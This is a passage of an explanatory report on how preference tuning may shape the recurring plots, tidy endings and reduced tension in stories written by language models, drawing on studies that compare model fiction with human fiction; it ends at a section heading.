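# Recurring plots and endings in AI-written fiction as evidence of the values instilled by preference tuning

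## What preference tuning is, and when a habit in fiction counts as a value

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to tell the same few stories when a request for fiction leaves the plot open. In one, a woman leaves a stressful city job and returns to the small town where she grew up. An elderly neighbour tells her that people are moving away, or that a developer wants to knock down the old buildings. She organises a festival, the town recovers its pride, and she decides to stay. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, describe this as the standard American story of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which they asked to "Write a 1500 word potential American story".

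Nobody asked for a festival, so it came from something in how the model was made. An obvious possible cause is preference tuning, the part of training in which developers push a model towards answers that people, or other models standing in for people, judged to be better. If tuning is responsible, stories might be evidence of the values it instils. A model that keeps writing reconciliations when nothing in the request calls for them may have acquired a preference for reconciliation, or it may have picked up the pattern from the many television scripts it was trained on. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what each step of training does to a story.

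### The training sequence

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One of its sample requests is for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and goes home. The request specifies the return home but leaves open whether the two quarrel, whether the seal minds being left behind, and what the bear has learned, if anything.

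Training starts with a base model, a network that developers train on a very large body of text only to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, sums up the result as "It continues you." Given the bear request, a base model may well write the story. It may also write another exercise, this time about a fox, because such requests often appear in lists of exercises. When it does write the story, the ending depends on what kind of text the request resembles, and over many runs the endings should be distributed roughly as they are in that kind of text.

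Everything after this point is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model to imitate those answers. InstructGPT used about 13,000 requests, and the writers came from a team of 40 contractors. One of them might write the story of the bear's day at the beach. From many such examples, the model learns to answer a request instead of continuing the text. It also learns whatever else the examples have in common, including the contractors' idea of how a nice story about a bear should end, before anyone has compared one ending with another.

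In preference tuning, the model writes several bear stories and a labeler ranks them. Suppose the friends wave goodbye in one story, the seal follows the bear inland and dies in another, and the labeler ranks the goodbye story higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers use such rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its stories score well. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 requests for the ranking step. They ran the reinforcement learning on another 31,000 with no human labels, so only the reward model's scores guided the training. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preferred and rejected answers directly, without a separate reward model. Both methods make the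 goodbye story more probable and the story in which the seal dies less probable. But the data contain only the order in which the labeler put the stories, so they don't show whether she disliked the death, the length, or one clumsy sentence.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. A bear story has no known answer, so a program can check little beyond whether it runs to 500 words and mentions the seal. In practice, developers also include tasks that a program can't check. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are all public. Their reinforcement learning data includes open-ended chat, some of it from a collection of user conversations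 that contains a lot of role-play. A language model scores the quality of each open-ended answer from 0 to 1 without a reference answer, so a story can earn a reward at this stage too.

In pipelines like this one, "preference" also doesn't necessarily mean a human rater's preference. No human rater chose between answers for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers. Every preferred answer came from Qwen 3 32B and every rejected answer from a related model about fifty times smaller, on the theory that a model can learn from the contrast in ability. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a broader Olmo 3 mix: 125,000 pairs that likewise set a strong model's answer against a weak one's, 125,000 in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the preferred and rejected answers from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 from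 longer conversations. If a model trained this way favors goodbyes on the beach, that preference may come from Qwen or GPT-4.1, and only indirectly from human raters.

### Defaults, collapse and calibration

A *narrative default* is a plot, ending or type of character that a model produces far more often than chance when the prompt leaves the choice open. The festival is a default, but the bear's return home isn't, because the prompt required it.

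*Mode collapse* is the concentration of a model's output on a few of the many acceptable answers. Judging how much concentration is too much requires a standard, and in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) that standard is a target set of texts. A model has collapsed when its outputs resemble one another more than the target texts do, and it can also err by varying too much. Mode collapse depends only on how varied the outputs are, so a model that ended every story with a massacre and one that ended every story with a festival would both have collapsed.

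*Homogenization*, a broader term, means growing similarity among texts from one model, from different models, or from the people who use them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) worry that long exposure to similar outputs may also make readers think more alike.

*Calibration*, in its everyday statistical sense, is about forecasts: rain should fall on 30% of the days that get a 30% forecast. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, carry the idea over to populations. On their definition a model is well calibrated to a group of people if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as that group is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

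$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* a response, *g* the reference group, and the two sides are the probabilities for the model and for the humans. For fiction, *y* has to stand for a kind of story, because no two writers produce the same text. Suppose that 30 of every 100 writers who took on the bear prompt would have the friends part forever. A calibrated model would do the same in about 30 runs of 100. One that did it twice would be miscalibrated, however charming the other 98 stories were. It follows that nobody can judge calibration from a single story.

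A *tuned value* is a consistent preference with evaluative content that the model acquired in post-training rather than pretraining. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a language model's values as a latent and stable preference structure that appears in its subjective judgments across diverse contexts. This report adds the condition about origin because a model could also have stable preferences that it picked up from the internet text used in pretraining. Neither definition requires the model to feel or believe anything.

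### Three explanations of a default

The straightforward explanation of the festival is that tuning rewarded a value. Raters, or the developers who wrote their instructions, thought it good for people in stories to reconcile and for communities to hold together. Raters therefore scored such stories higher, and training made the model more likely to write them.

The model may instead have inherited the pattern from its pretraining text. Rettberg and Wigers think it likely that a model trained on self-published novels and scripts from Hallmark, an American producer of formulaic television romances, would reproduce their plots. In that case, the model would have learned to write about festivals before any rater saw a story. But post-training also includes texts to imitate. If the contractors who wrote the SFT examples liked festivals, the model could have learned the pattern from those examples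 during post-training, even though no one had ranked it above an alternative.

The remaining explanation is an accident of optimization, in which tuning produced the habit but nobody favoured what the habit expresses. The best-developed candidate is typicality bias. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as raters' tendency to prefer familiar text, whatever its other merits. A festival plot might then win its comparisons because it is familiar. In a culture whose best-known stories ended in massacre, raters with the same bias would push the model towards massacres. A habit could also come from unrelated preference data, if the preferred answers share some trait that no one was selecting for.

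These explanations can all be true of one habit, so the realistic question is how much each contributed. The festival may come from old scripts, raters may choose it slightly more often because it is familiar, and some may approve of the moral. Tuning may then turn a common ending into a nearly universal one.

### Four tests

A good first test is whether the habit first appears in post-training, and the cleanest way to check is to compare successive versions of one model. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same story openings to four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, saved after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR. The four share their architecture, size and pretraining, so a difference between one version and the next should come from the training stage between them. The comparison between the base model and the SFT version is the least clean because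 their prompts also differ. The base model receives only the opening, while the later versions receive it in chat format with an instruction to continue.

A clear result on timing rules out pretraining as the source of a habit, but it can't show whether the habit is a value or an accident. It also can't identify the training method responsible unless the stages are known. For example, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", but drew its examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The author then had to publish a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, because OpenAI had trained that model on the same human feedback data by a method that was technically not RLHF.

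To count as a value, a habit in fiction must have evaluative content. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, roughly characterises values as facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted, and adds that in practice an AI system can only align with people's beliefs about such things. Recurring forgiveness plots meet this condition, since a story in which a daughter forgives her father usually presents forgiving as the better course. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) deals with recurring names such as Elara and Elias, which don't meet it, because changing every Elara to Joan wouldn't change what any of the stories presents as good.

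Much of what interests critics of AI fiction falls between the two. Low conflict might express a dislike of conflict, or it might be a convention of short, inoffensive fiction. A writer can also depict something without endorsing it, as crime novelists do with murder. This objection still applies to a model's defaults, but it is weaker there because the model has made the same unforced choice thousands of times.

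Raters' judgments are ambiguous in the same way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes judging something good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. A labeler who thinks the goodbye story is a good bedtime story has made only the first kind of judgment, and may have no view on how friendships should end. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the usual method treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.

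Persistence, meaning whether the habit survives contrary instructions and appears in other tasks, is the hardest of the four to interpret. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe model judgments that "swing", because small changes of wording can flip them, but also show "rigidity", a pull back towards particular stances that resists correction. If both are present, a single tragedy written to order proves very little, as does a single relapse into festivals, so the test needs many runs. Even then, failure to write a bleak ending on request may reflect a missing skill, and success is ambiguous too, because a kind person can write a cruel story if asked. Behaviour in other tasks is therefore more telling. If a model reconciles its characters and also nudges users towards reconciliation when they ask about a real family quarrel, the habit looks much more like a value than a genre convention.

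The remaining question is whether the habit can be linked to something that raters or developers preferred. The evidence might be a published guideline, a set of preference pairs, or the scores that a reward model gives to two stories that differ only in their endings. Raters did choose the festival ending, but because of typicality bias, they may have chosen it for its familiarity rather than its happiness. The comparison therefore has to use an equally familiar unhappy ending. Outsiders cannot inspect the preference data for most commercial models, so they have to rely on guidelines and inference.

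Only a habit that passes all four deserves the name of tuned value without qualification.

### Aligned with what?

Even if the festival passes, we can call it a success of alignment only after saying what the model is supposed to be aligned with. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) uses a term from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau to argue that sweeping talk of alignment works only while it stays abstract, and that anyone who wants to align an actual model has to choose some measurable signal. Gabriel lists six things a model could be aligned with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. For fiction, most of the disagreement is over three standards.

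One standard is the developer's stated intent. If a company says its model should be warm and avoid gratuitous harm, gentle stories are aligned by that standard, whatever critics think of them. But the training signal can differ from the stated intent. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned their model to the preferences of their labelers, of the researchers who wrote the labelers' instructions, and implicitly of the customers whose requests they used. They do not claim that these are the right people to align a model to. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

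Another standard is the individual reader's preference, and Gabriel's distinctions are useful here. A reader who asks for "a story" and gets the festival has had her instruction followed. She may also pick it over the alternative, which makes it her revealed preference. If she had known that the next nine stories would also end with a festival, she might have chosen differently, and that choice would be her informed preference. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also raises the question of whether only the user should count, or other affected people too. One practical way to handle differences in taste is for the model to faithfully adopt whatever perspective someone specifies, which Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism. This helps readers who know what to ask for, but not a reader who types "write me a story" and hopes for a surprise.

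The third standard is the variety of human fiction, and calibration applies here. Someone has to choose whose fiction to use, even though this standard seems the most objective of the three. Magazine fiction, fan fiction and folk tales have different endings in different proportions. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a general-purpose model has no obvious target population, and that for many open-ended requests no one has data on how often people give each response. Matching frequencies also means reproducing whatever is common, even when it is harmful.

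An overall match can also mislead. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the groups still matches the overall rate of 50%, even though it is badly wrong about both. In the same way, a model that swaps the rates of happy endings in romance and horror could get a perfect score for variety while most of its romances end unhappily. But a narrow range of endings is not a fault where people agree. For example, nearly every parent who tells the bear story at bedtime will have the bear get home alive.

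The standards can conflict even when each is clear. Wu and Bodhwani note that predicting what one person likes does not show that a model represents a population, and that calibration to a population does not guarantee a suitable answer for any one person. If 30% of human stories end unhappily, a calibrated model will give an unhappy ending to 30% of the people who didn't specify one, including some who wanted a happy one. A model that always writes happy endings may suit more of those readers even though it is badly miscalibrated.

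## Plots and endings in model stories compared with human stories

### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers asked gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, 11,800 in all, changing only the nationality in the prompt. Mostly the scenery changed from country to country. The plot in which a festival saves an American town also appears in stories set in villages elsewhere. In one story for Ghana, the village elders are weary and the young people are absorbed in their phones, so the protagonist organises a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. In the Norwegian stories, a young woman, usually called Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin, walks into the forest and meets a spirit, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. She restores the balance by organising the village or by coming to terms with herself.

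Norwegian folk tales tend to follow the opposite pattern. Askeladden, the hero of the best-known ones, leaves an oppressive family, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going home.

Even stories about war mostly follow this pattern. In one of the Palestinian stories, soldiers drive the villagers out of their homes and into a refugee camp. The heroine holds meetings, a journalist hears about them, the villagers paint murals, people around the world protest for years, and a peace agreement finally lets everyone return. Rettberg and Wigers count this among the most explicit descriptions of injustice in the 50 Palestinian stories, none of which use words like "gun" or "kill". War is further in the background in the Israeli stories, where the threat may be a developer who wants to build hotels on an olive grove. There are exceptions, such as a Palestinian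 story in which soldiers advance on a group of young men with batons raised and the struggle is still going on at the end.

Romance is almost absent from the gpt-4o-mini stories, which is hard to explain if the model simply inherited its plot. Rettberg and Wigers suspect Hallmark films as a source, and a New York Times analysis of 424 of these films found that 40% begin with a return to a small town. But Hallmark films are romances, so if the model had only copied the formula, the woman who comes home should have fallen in love there. Something seems to have removed the love story but kept the return to a small town. This may have happened before post-training, because developers filter web text for pornography, and one definition of toxic language that researchers have applied to novels includes flirtation. It may also have happened during post-training. Rettberg and Wigers think that deliberate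 filtering and the averaging of training text both contributed to the blandness of the stories, but part of their argument rests on OpenAI's description of its o-series reasoning models, which don't include gpt-4o-mini.

The collection has other limits as evidence. It comes from one small model, and nobody read all the stories. Rettberg read those from four countries closely, sampled many others, and found that after ten stories from a country the same material kept coming back. The claim that the plot dominates is therefore a careful reader's judgement, not a count. The prompt also contains the odd word "potential", which was included because without it the model often summarised existing novels in early tests and usually answered in the local language in later ones. Asking for "a potential Norwegian story" sounds like asking for something representative of Norway, and heritage is the obvious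 theme for that. Rettberg and Wigers leave open whether the prompt caused the sameness.

The study also had no matched human stories. If 50 Norwegians were asked to write a 1,500-word "potential Norwegian story" for a stranger, many would surely include stock elements such as a fjord or a grandmother, so similar elements in the model's stories may not set them apart from human ones.

### Film plots and the missing downfalls

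An earlier experiment did compare model and human writing, but it used plot summaries rather than full stories. For *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 819 Wikipedia synopses of recent English-language films, leaving out famous ones. They disguised the names, and GPT-4 wrote its own synopsis from each film's title, genre and opening situation. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis then sorted 440 of the synopses into seven arcs, based on how the protagonist's fortunes rise and fall. The scheme goes back to the novelist Kurt Vonnegut.

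| Arc | Protagonist's fortunes | Film synopses | GPT-4 synopses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a hole | fall, then recovery | 30.7% | 51.3% |
| Double man in a hole | two falls and two recoveries | 21.0% | 12.6% |
| Cinderella | rise, fall, rise | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| Rags to riches | steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| Riches to rags | steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus | fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
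| Icarus | rise, then fall | 4.9% | 2.9% |

The last three arcs, which leave the protagonist badly off, together account for about 29% of the film synopses and 6% of GPT-4's. If films are the reference group, GPT-4 wrote far too few unhappy endings.

The major setback and the climax also came earlier in GPT-4's synopses than in the human ones. The protagonist's emotions were more positive and less intense, and the difference grew from the midpoint on. One annotator complained that characters make a plan and everything goes according to it, and that conflicts end by "talking it out" or through "community effort". This pattern is close to the festival plot, although it came from a different model that wasn't asked for a national story.

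Tian and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have pushed GPT-4 towards a positive, helpful stance, but they didn't test a base model, so this is a guess. Another of their results counts somewhat against a simple aversion to sad endings. When they asked GPT-4 for a particular arc, it produced the right one 54% of the time on average. If it simply avoided sad endings, it should have failed mainly on the three arcs that end in a downfall. It succeeded only 33% of the time on riches to rags, but it did equally badly on Cinderella, which ends well, and it succeeded 67% of the time on Icarus and 64% on Oedipus. GPT-4 could therefore usually write a downfall when asked, though it rarely wrote one otherwise.

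These summaries are a few hundred words long and come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, so they are now mostly of historical interest. A summary also conveys little of an ending's tone. If a film leaves its hero alive and employed but miserable, an annotator tracking his fortunes may still record a recovery.

### Ten thousand prompts, six stories each

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) made a far larger comparison, using newer models and full-length stories. It started with 10,272 human short stories from Books3, a collection of copyrighted books. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, read each story and wrote a prompt of up to 120 words that could have led to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from every prompt, apart from 24 refusals. Including the human originals, this gave 61,608 texts with an average length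 of almost 4,800 words.

Russell and colleagues used language models for most of the reading. They set aside 100 prompts and the 600 corresponding stories to develop a set of questions. GPT-5.1 reduced each story to an outline under ten headings, such as characters, events, setting and the order of telling, which kept the plot and dropped most of the wording. It then compared the six outlines for each prompt, without labels showing who wrote each one, and proposed multiple-choice questions to tell the sources apart, such as whether the protagonist's choices or outside events drive the resolution. Three rounds produced 408 questions. The researchers merged near-duplicates, leaving 304, which the study calls "features". Gemini 3 Flash read every story in full and answered these questions about it.

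Gemini's answers were stable across five repeated runs, with an agreement of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two people also answered 240 items on 12 of the stories. They agreed with Gemini at 0.84 on average, compared with 0.74 with each other. This is reassuring about the questions they covered, but at least 64 of the 304 questions had no human check because the two people answered only 240 items.

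The researchers then trained a classifier on the answers to all the questions except those about style. It scored 93.2% at separating human from machine stories, on a measure that weights the two classes equally. The signal therefore doesn't depend on overused words or punctuation. After Gemini rewrote the clichés and overwritten passages in 278 of its own stories, the score for Gemini stories fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

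From the 304 features, Russell and colleagues singled out 30 that reliably separate human stories from those of all five models. These are the ones that bear most closely on values:

| Feature | Human stories | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments explicitly on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Protagonist's choice drives the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| Events resolve through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
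| Protagonist's choices are morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Characters use dialogue for philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |

A story with all the traits more common in machine-written fiction would follow one person through one problem to a decision or a change of heart, and its narrator would explain what it meant. The story of the woman who decides to stay in her home town would fit this pattern, although the premises here range from horror to science fiction.

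None of these habits is universal. Fewer than half of the model stories resolve through acceptance, and about half of the human narrators also comment on the theme. The figures are also weaker evidence about morals than they appear. The 77% counts any narrator who states a lesson, whether it recommends forgiveness or revenge. Similarly, a story whose protagonist isn't morally ambivalent may present his choices as clearly right or clearly wrong. The table does show that these models leave less of the moral interpretation to the reader than the human authors do.

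### Differences between the models

All five models received the same prompts, so differences between their stories have to come from the models. Gemini has the tidiest endings and the bleakest settings, with 88% of its stories tagged as bleak and oppressive. GPT-5.4 uses gossip and rumour as a plot device in 64% of its stories, against 44 to 55% for the other sources. It also subverts expectations and leaves reconciliations partial or ambiguous more often than the other models. Claude's stories escalate the least, favour epilogues and quiet endings, and treat literary tradition with reverence. Kimi has hardly any distinctive traits.

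The reconciliation habit is weaker in GPT-5.4 than in other companies' models, so preference tuning alone can't explain it. It must depend on what each company tuned for, or on what its model had read. This counts against any theory that preference tuning instils the same narrative values in every model.

The five models still resemble one another more than any of them resembles the human authors. Russell and colleagues represented each story as a point in the space of features and measured the distances between the average positions for each model and for the humans. The two least similar models were 6.0 apart, while the model closest to the humans was 6.2 away from them. Human stories also varied more, lying about a fifth farther from their own average than the model stories did from theirs.

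The researchers also measured each story's rarity by its distance from its 25 nearest neighbours in the whole collection. The average human story was rarer than 71% of the collection, and the average model story was rarer than 49%. The human version was the rarest of the six for 58% of the prompts, compared with 17% expected by chance. Part of this difference arises because models wrote five of every six stories in the collection. A model story therefore has many more neighbours of its own kind, and a human story would look somewhat rare even if human authors were no more varied. The comparison of spread doesn't have this problem, because it measures each group against its own average. Models also wrote about half of the rarest 1% of stories in the test set (41, compared with 42 by people).

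### How the comparison shapes the gaps

The human stories in Books3 are published fiction that the researchers found in anthologies. Editors had already chosen them, probably in part for the ambiguity and surprise that the models' stories lack. Some are classics, such as *The Yellow Wallpaper* and *Heart of Darkness*. A gap between these stories and GPT-5.4's could reflect the values that tuning gave the model, or it could reflect the difference in skill between writers whose stories were good enough to reprint and nearly everyone else.

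Comparisons with amateurs help to separate the two. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used 200 recent stories from a Reddit forum for short fiction, divided equally among domestic, romance, suspense and science fiction or fantasy. Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote a prompt for each story, and eight fairly small models, including gpt-4o-mini, produced 4,400 stories from these prompts. A classifier labelled every protagonist on eight pairs of opposing traits from literary theory, such as complex or simple and transparent or opaque.

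On seven of the eight dimensions, the typical human protagonist and the typical model protagonist were alike. Both were coherent, fully drawn and easy to read, for example. They differed on closure. Most human protagonists still had something unresolved at the end, while most model protagonists' stories came to a clear conclusion. In a finer comparison, model characters were also more stylised, meaning closer to stock types, and more likely to change during the story. Model stories therefore still have tidier endings when the human writers are hobbyists rather than published authors.

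This is only a tendency, however, and the evidence for it is rough. When Brei and colleagues ran the same prompts repeatedly, only 3% of the prompts produced the same closure label every time. The classifier also made many mistakes. On a test set, it labeled 25% of the characters closed, while human annotators labeled 41% closed. The models were also told to write "a complete short story", which encourages closure, and the people on Reddit had no such instruction.

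A deeper problem with both studies is that the human authors never saw the prompts. They wrote their stories first, and a model then wrote prompts based on them. Russell and colleagues told Gemini to convey each story's essence, theme or style. One of the resulting prompts asks for a story about a bone expert, Temperance Brennan, who joins a police investigation of burned human remains that will challenge her academic detachment, "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". This prompt supplies both the story's meaning and its ending, a change of outlook. If the five models then state the theme and resolve the plot in Brennan's thoughts, they are partly following instructions and not only falling back on a narrative default.

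In other respects, a reconstructed prompt makes the models look more human than they are. It supplies a premise, setting and conflict that a person invented, so a model told to write about charred bones in Charlotte can't fall back on a harvest festival. The figures for theme and acceptance are therefore probably higher than they would be for unprompted stories, and the figures for plot don't show which plots the models would produce on their own. Rettberg and Wigers studied those plots, so their collection remains useful despite its faults.

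GPT-5.1 looked for questions that would separate the sources of the stories, and a feature could join the final 30 only if humans and models differed on it by at least 20 percentage points, or by 0.20 on a numerical scale. The five models also had to give roughly similar results. The researchers found the questions on one set of stories and measured the answers on another, much larger one, so the gaps aren't flukes. But because every feature was chosen for showing a difference, the list can't show that human and model stories are different on the whole.

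Length may explain part of the gap in subplots, because a shorter story has less room for a second plot. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi averaged about 3,000 words per story, roughly half as many as the prompts asked for or the human authors wrote. Russell and colleagues showed that their classifier works just as well on stories of matched length. This supports the finding that the sources differ, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length on individual percentages.

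### Friendlier characters, earlier answers

Two other measurements bear on conflict without relying on a model to interpret themes. Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, turned science fiction stories into networks of characters. They cut each story into about a hundred short passages and linked two characters whenever both appeared in the same passage. A sentiment-detection program rated each passage as positive or negative, and the ratings of the passages two characters shared determined whether their link was positive or negative. The study compared about 250 stories from each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5) with 168 human-written stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old, out-of-copyright books.

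In the model stories, 34% to 47% of possible character pairs were linked, compared with 18% in the human stories. Links in the model stories were also more often positive, at about 83% for GPT-4o and 62% to 69% for the other three models, compared with 47% for the human authors. These shares are converted from the average sign, which Nonaka and Perry report on a scale from −1 to 1. In the human stories, characters who shared negative scenes tended to form clusters, as they would in a feud or a mutiny. In the model stories, negative links were more scattered and positive links formed the tight groups, such as a friendly crew exploring the galaxy.

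The difference in density deserves little weight. The models had to write ten chapters with 19 characters and saw the cast list again before each chapter. They also repeat names where a human writer would use "he", and the program recognises only names, so it finds more of their characters in each passage. The difference in friendliness doesn't depend on these factors, but the sign reflects the mood of a passage and not the relationship, so two devoted friends who spend the story running from a monster would be classified as enemies. Old magazine science fiction probably has many such stories. The safest reading is that characters in the model stories meet in more pleasant circumstances.

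Tension is separate from hostility, since even a polite dinner can be tense. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures tension by how hard the ending is to guess. After each sentence, from the first tenth of a story onwards, one model writes 100 possible endings and another checks how many match what really happens. If 85 don't match, the story scores 0.85 at that point. The stories came from the *New Yorker*, two collections of amateur fiction, and the ten models that ranked highest on a creative writing leaderboard.

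*New Yorker* stories averaged 0.77 over their full length, the two amateur collections 0.69 and 0.66, and the model stories 0.63. The difference was much larger near the end. In the last fifth of the text, 61% of the guesses about a *New Yorker* story were still wrong, compared with 31% and 38% for the amateur collections and 22% for the model stories. When uncertainty rose in a model story, it soon fell most of the way back.

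The size of the gap also depends heavily on which human writers the models are compared with. The late gap between the *New Yorker* and the amateurs is well over half as large as the one between the *New Yorker* and the models. Most people write stories with low tension, and the models' stories have somewhat less. Part of the remaining difference may come from the method of measurement, because a language model guesses the endings and could predict another language model's endings more easily than a person's. Sui and colleagues compared their scores with the judgements of five expert readers, and the two rankings broadly agreed, but the test covered only six stories.

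They also found a possible reason why nobody had corrected the habit. The leaderboard uses a Claude model to judge writing on 22 criteria, which don't include tension. GPT-5.2 scored 83.8 on that rubric and the *New Yorker* scored 78.6. A developer who tuned a model towards such scores would have no reason to make its stories more suspenseful.

### Are the endings happy?

Critics often say that AI stories have happy endings, but "happy ending" can mean several things, which these studies measured separately. If it means that the protagonist ends up well off, the direct evidence comes from the film synopses, in which GPT-4 avoided nearly all the downfalls. That is a large effect in one old model. The comparison with five newer models doesn't show whether it persists, because none of the 30 core features measures whether things turn out well. The newer models may still write more happy endings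 than human authors, since a difference of 15 percentage points would have been too small for the feature to be included in the core set.

There is even less evidence that models favour joy. One model sets 88% of its stories in bleak and oppressive places, so its fiction isn't cheerful even when the endings are neat. GPT-5.4's stories, in which quarrels are only partly mended, aren't cheerful either. Brei and colleagues conjecture that characters in model stories change so often because they start out sad and end up joyful, but other evidence points to calm. In one example from Li and colleagues, a painter wakes after an uncanny episode, and the fully trained Olmo model has him feel "strangely refreshed", whereas the base model had him paralysed with dread.

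The evidence that model stories are tidy is much stronger. Different research teams, using different methods, found that published authors and Reddit amateurs both leave more unresolved than the models do. But tidiness is weak evidence about values, because a detective story can be tidy whether the murderer hangs or repents. A preference for finished plots could simply come from raters' sense of what a complete answer looks like.

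"Settled" therefore describes these endings better than "happy". The characters have stopped struggling, whether or not they got what they wanted, and the narrator has usually explained why that is all right.

Acceptance is the part of this pattern that most clearly expresses a value. When a character's inner understanding resolves a story's main problem, the story normally treats that understanding as an achievement. Models resolved 47% of their stories this way, compared with 27% for human authors, and even if the prompts inflated the models' figure, a habit of this size would be worth explaining. What it would show about the models' values depends on what the characters accept. Most traditions regard a widow who comes to terms with her husband's death as wise, but the feature counts her in the same way as a tenant who comes to terms with an unjust eviction.

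## How alike the stories are across runs and across companies' models

Someone who asks a chatbot for one story can't tell whether the next person would get much the same story, or whether a rival company's model would write it too. Jiang and colleagues call similarity among one model's outputs "intra-model repetition" and similarity between different models' outputs "inter-model homogeneity". This section uses "repetition" for the first and "convergence" for the second.

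A model can repeat itself without resembling any other. Suppose that every version of the bear story ends in either a parting or a reunion, and that model A chooses ending *y* with probability $p_A(y)$. Then

$$\text{repetition of A} = \sum_y p_A(y)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{convergence of A and B} = \sum_y p_A(y)\,p_B(y)$$

Repetition is the chance that two stories by model A end the same way, and convergence is the chance that a story by model A ends the same way as one by model B. If every story ends in either a parting or a reunion, and both models write partings 90% of the time, repetition and convergence are both 82%. If A writes partings 90% of the time and B writes reunions 90% of the time, repetition is still 82% for each model, but convergence falls to 18%. One company's quirk is enough to explain repetition, but strong convergence requires something the companies have in common, which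 may not be the values they instilled.

### The second left

Stories can each look original and still be alike. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembles this. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and in others he walks the man there. A bakery appears as a landmark in 16. Someone who read only one continuation would probably think the bakery was the author's own invention, but after ten it would look like a formula.

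Taking the second left expresses no value, but a policeman who always helps might. Most people would probably have him help too, but nobody asked any people to continue the story, so we can't tell from this example whether his help reflects a value instilled by preference tuning.

To measure such echoes in whole stories, Xu and colleagues cut each story into segments of 30 or 50 words. At each break, a model writes 20 new continuations from that point. GPT-4 then checks whether each continuation contains a plot element like the one in a given later segment, ignoring names and particular objects. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations branching off after segment *j* that contain the plot of segment *i*, the score of segment *i* is

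$$SG_i = -\,\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^{j} \log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^{j}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

A high score means the segment is unusual. The weights $\lambda^j$ make early branches count for more, because a plot element is more of a cliché if the model produces it after seeing only the first few lines.

On 50 Reddit prompts and 50 summaries of television episodes, the human originals scored well above stories by GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3. When GPT-4 instead of LLaMA-3 wrote the continuations for 40 of LLaMA-3's stories, the stories' scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts. Human stories scored more than 6 points above LLaMA-3's. GPT-4 therefore came up with LLaMA-3's plots almost as readily as LLaMA-3 did.

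The size of the human lead is harder to interpret, because most of the scale lies between a segment being echoed once in 20 continuations and never being echoed. A segment echoed once in 20 continuations at every break scores 3.0. The most unusual segments in the published example score 13.82, apparently because the program substitutes one in a million when it finds no echo.

Models also wrote all the continuations, including those for the human stories, so a twist that many Reddit users would have thought of still counts as unique if GPT-4 never writes it. The scores show that the models repeat themselves and each other, but they don't measure how much human writers do the same.

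### The story in the middle

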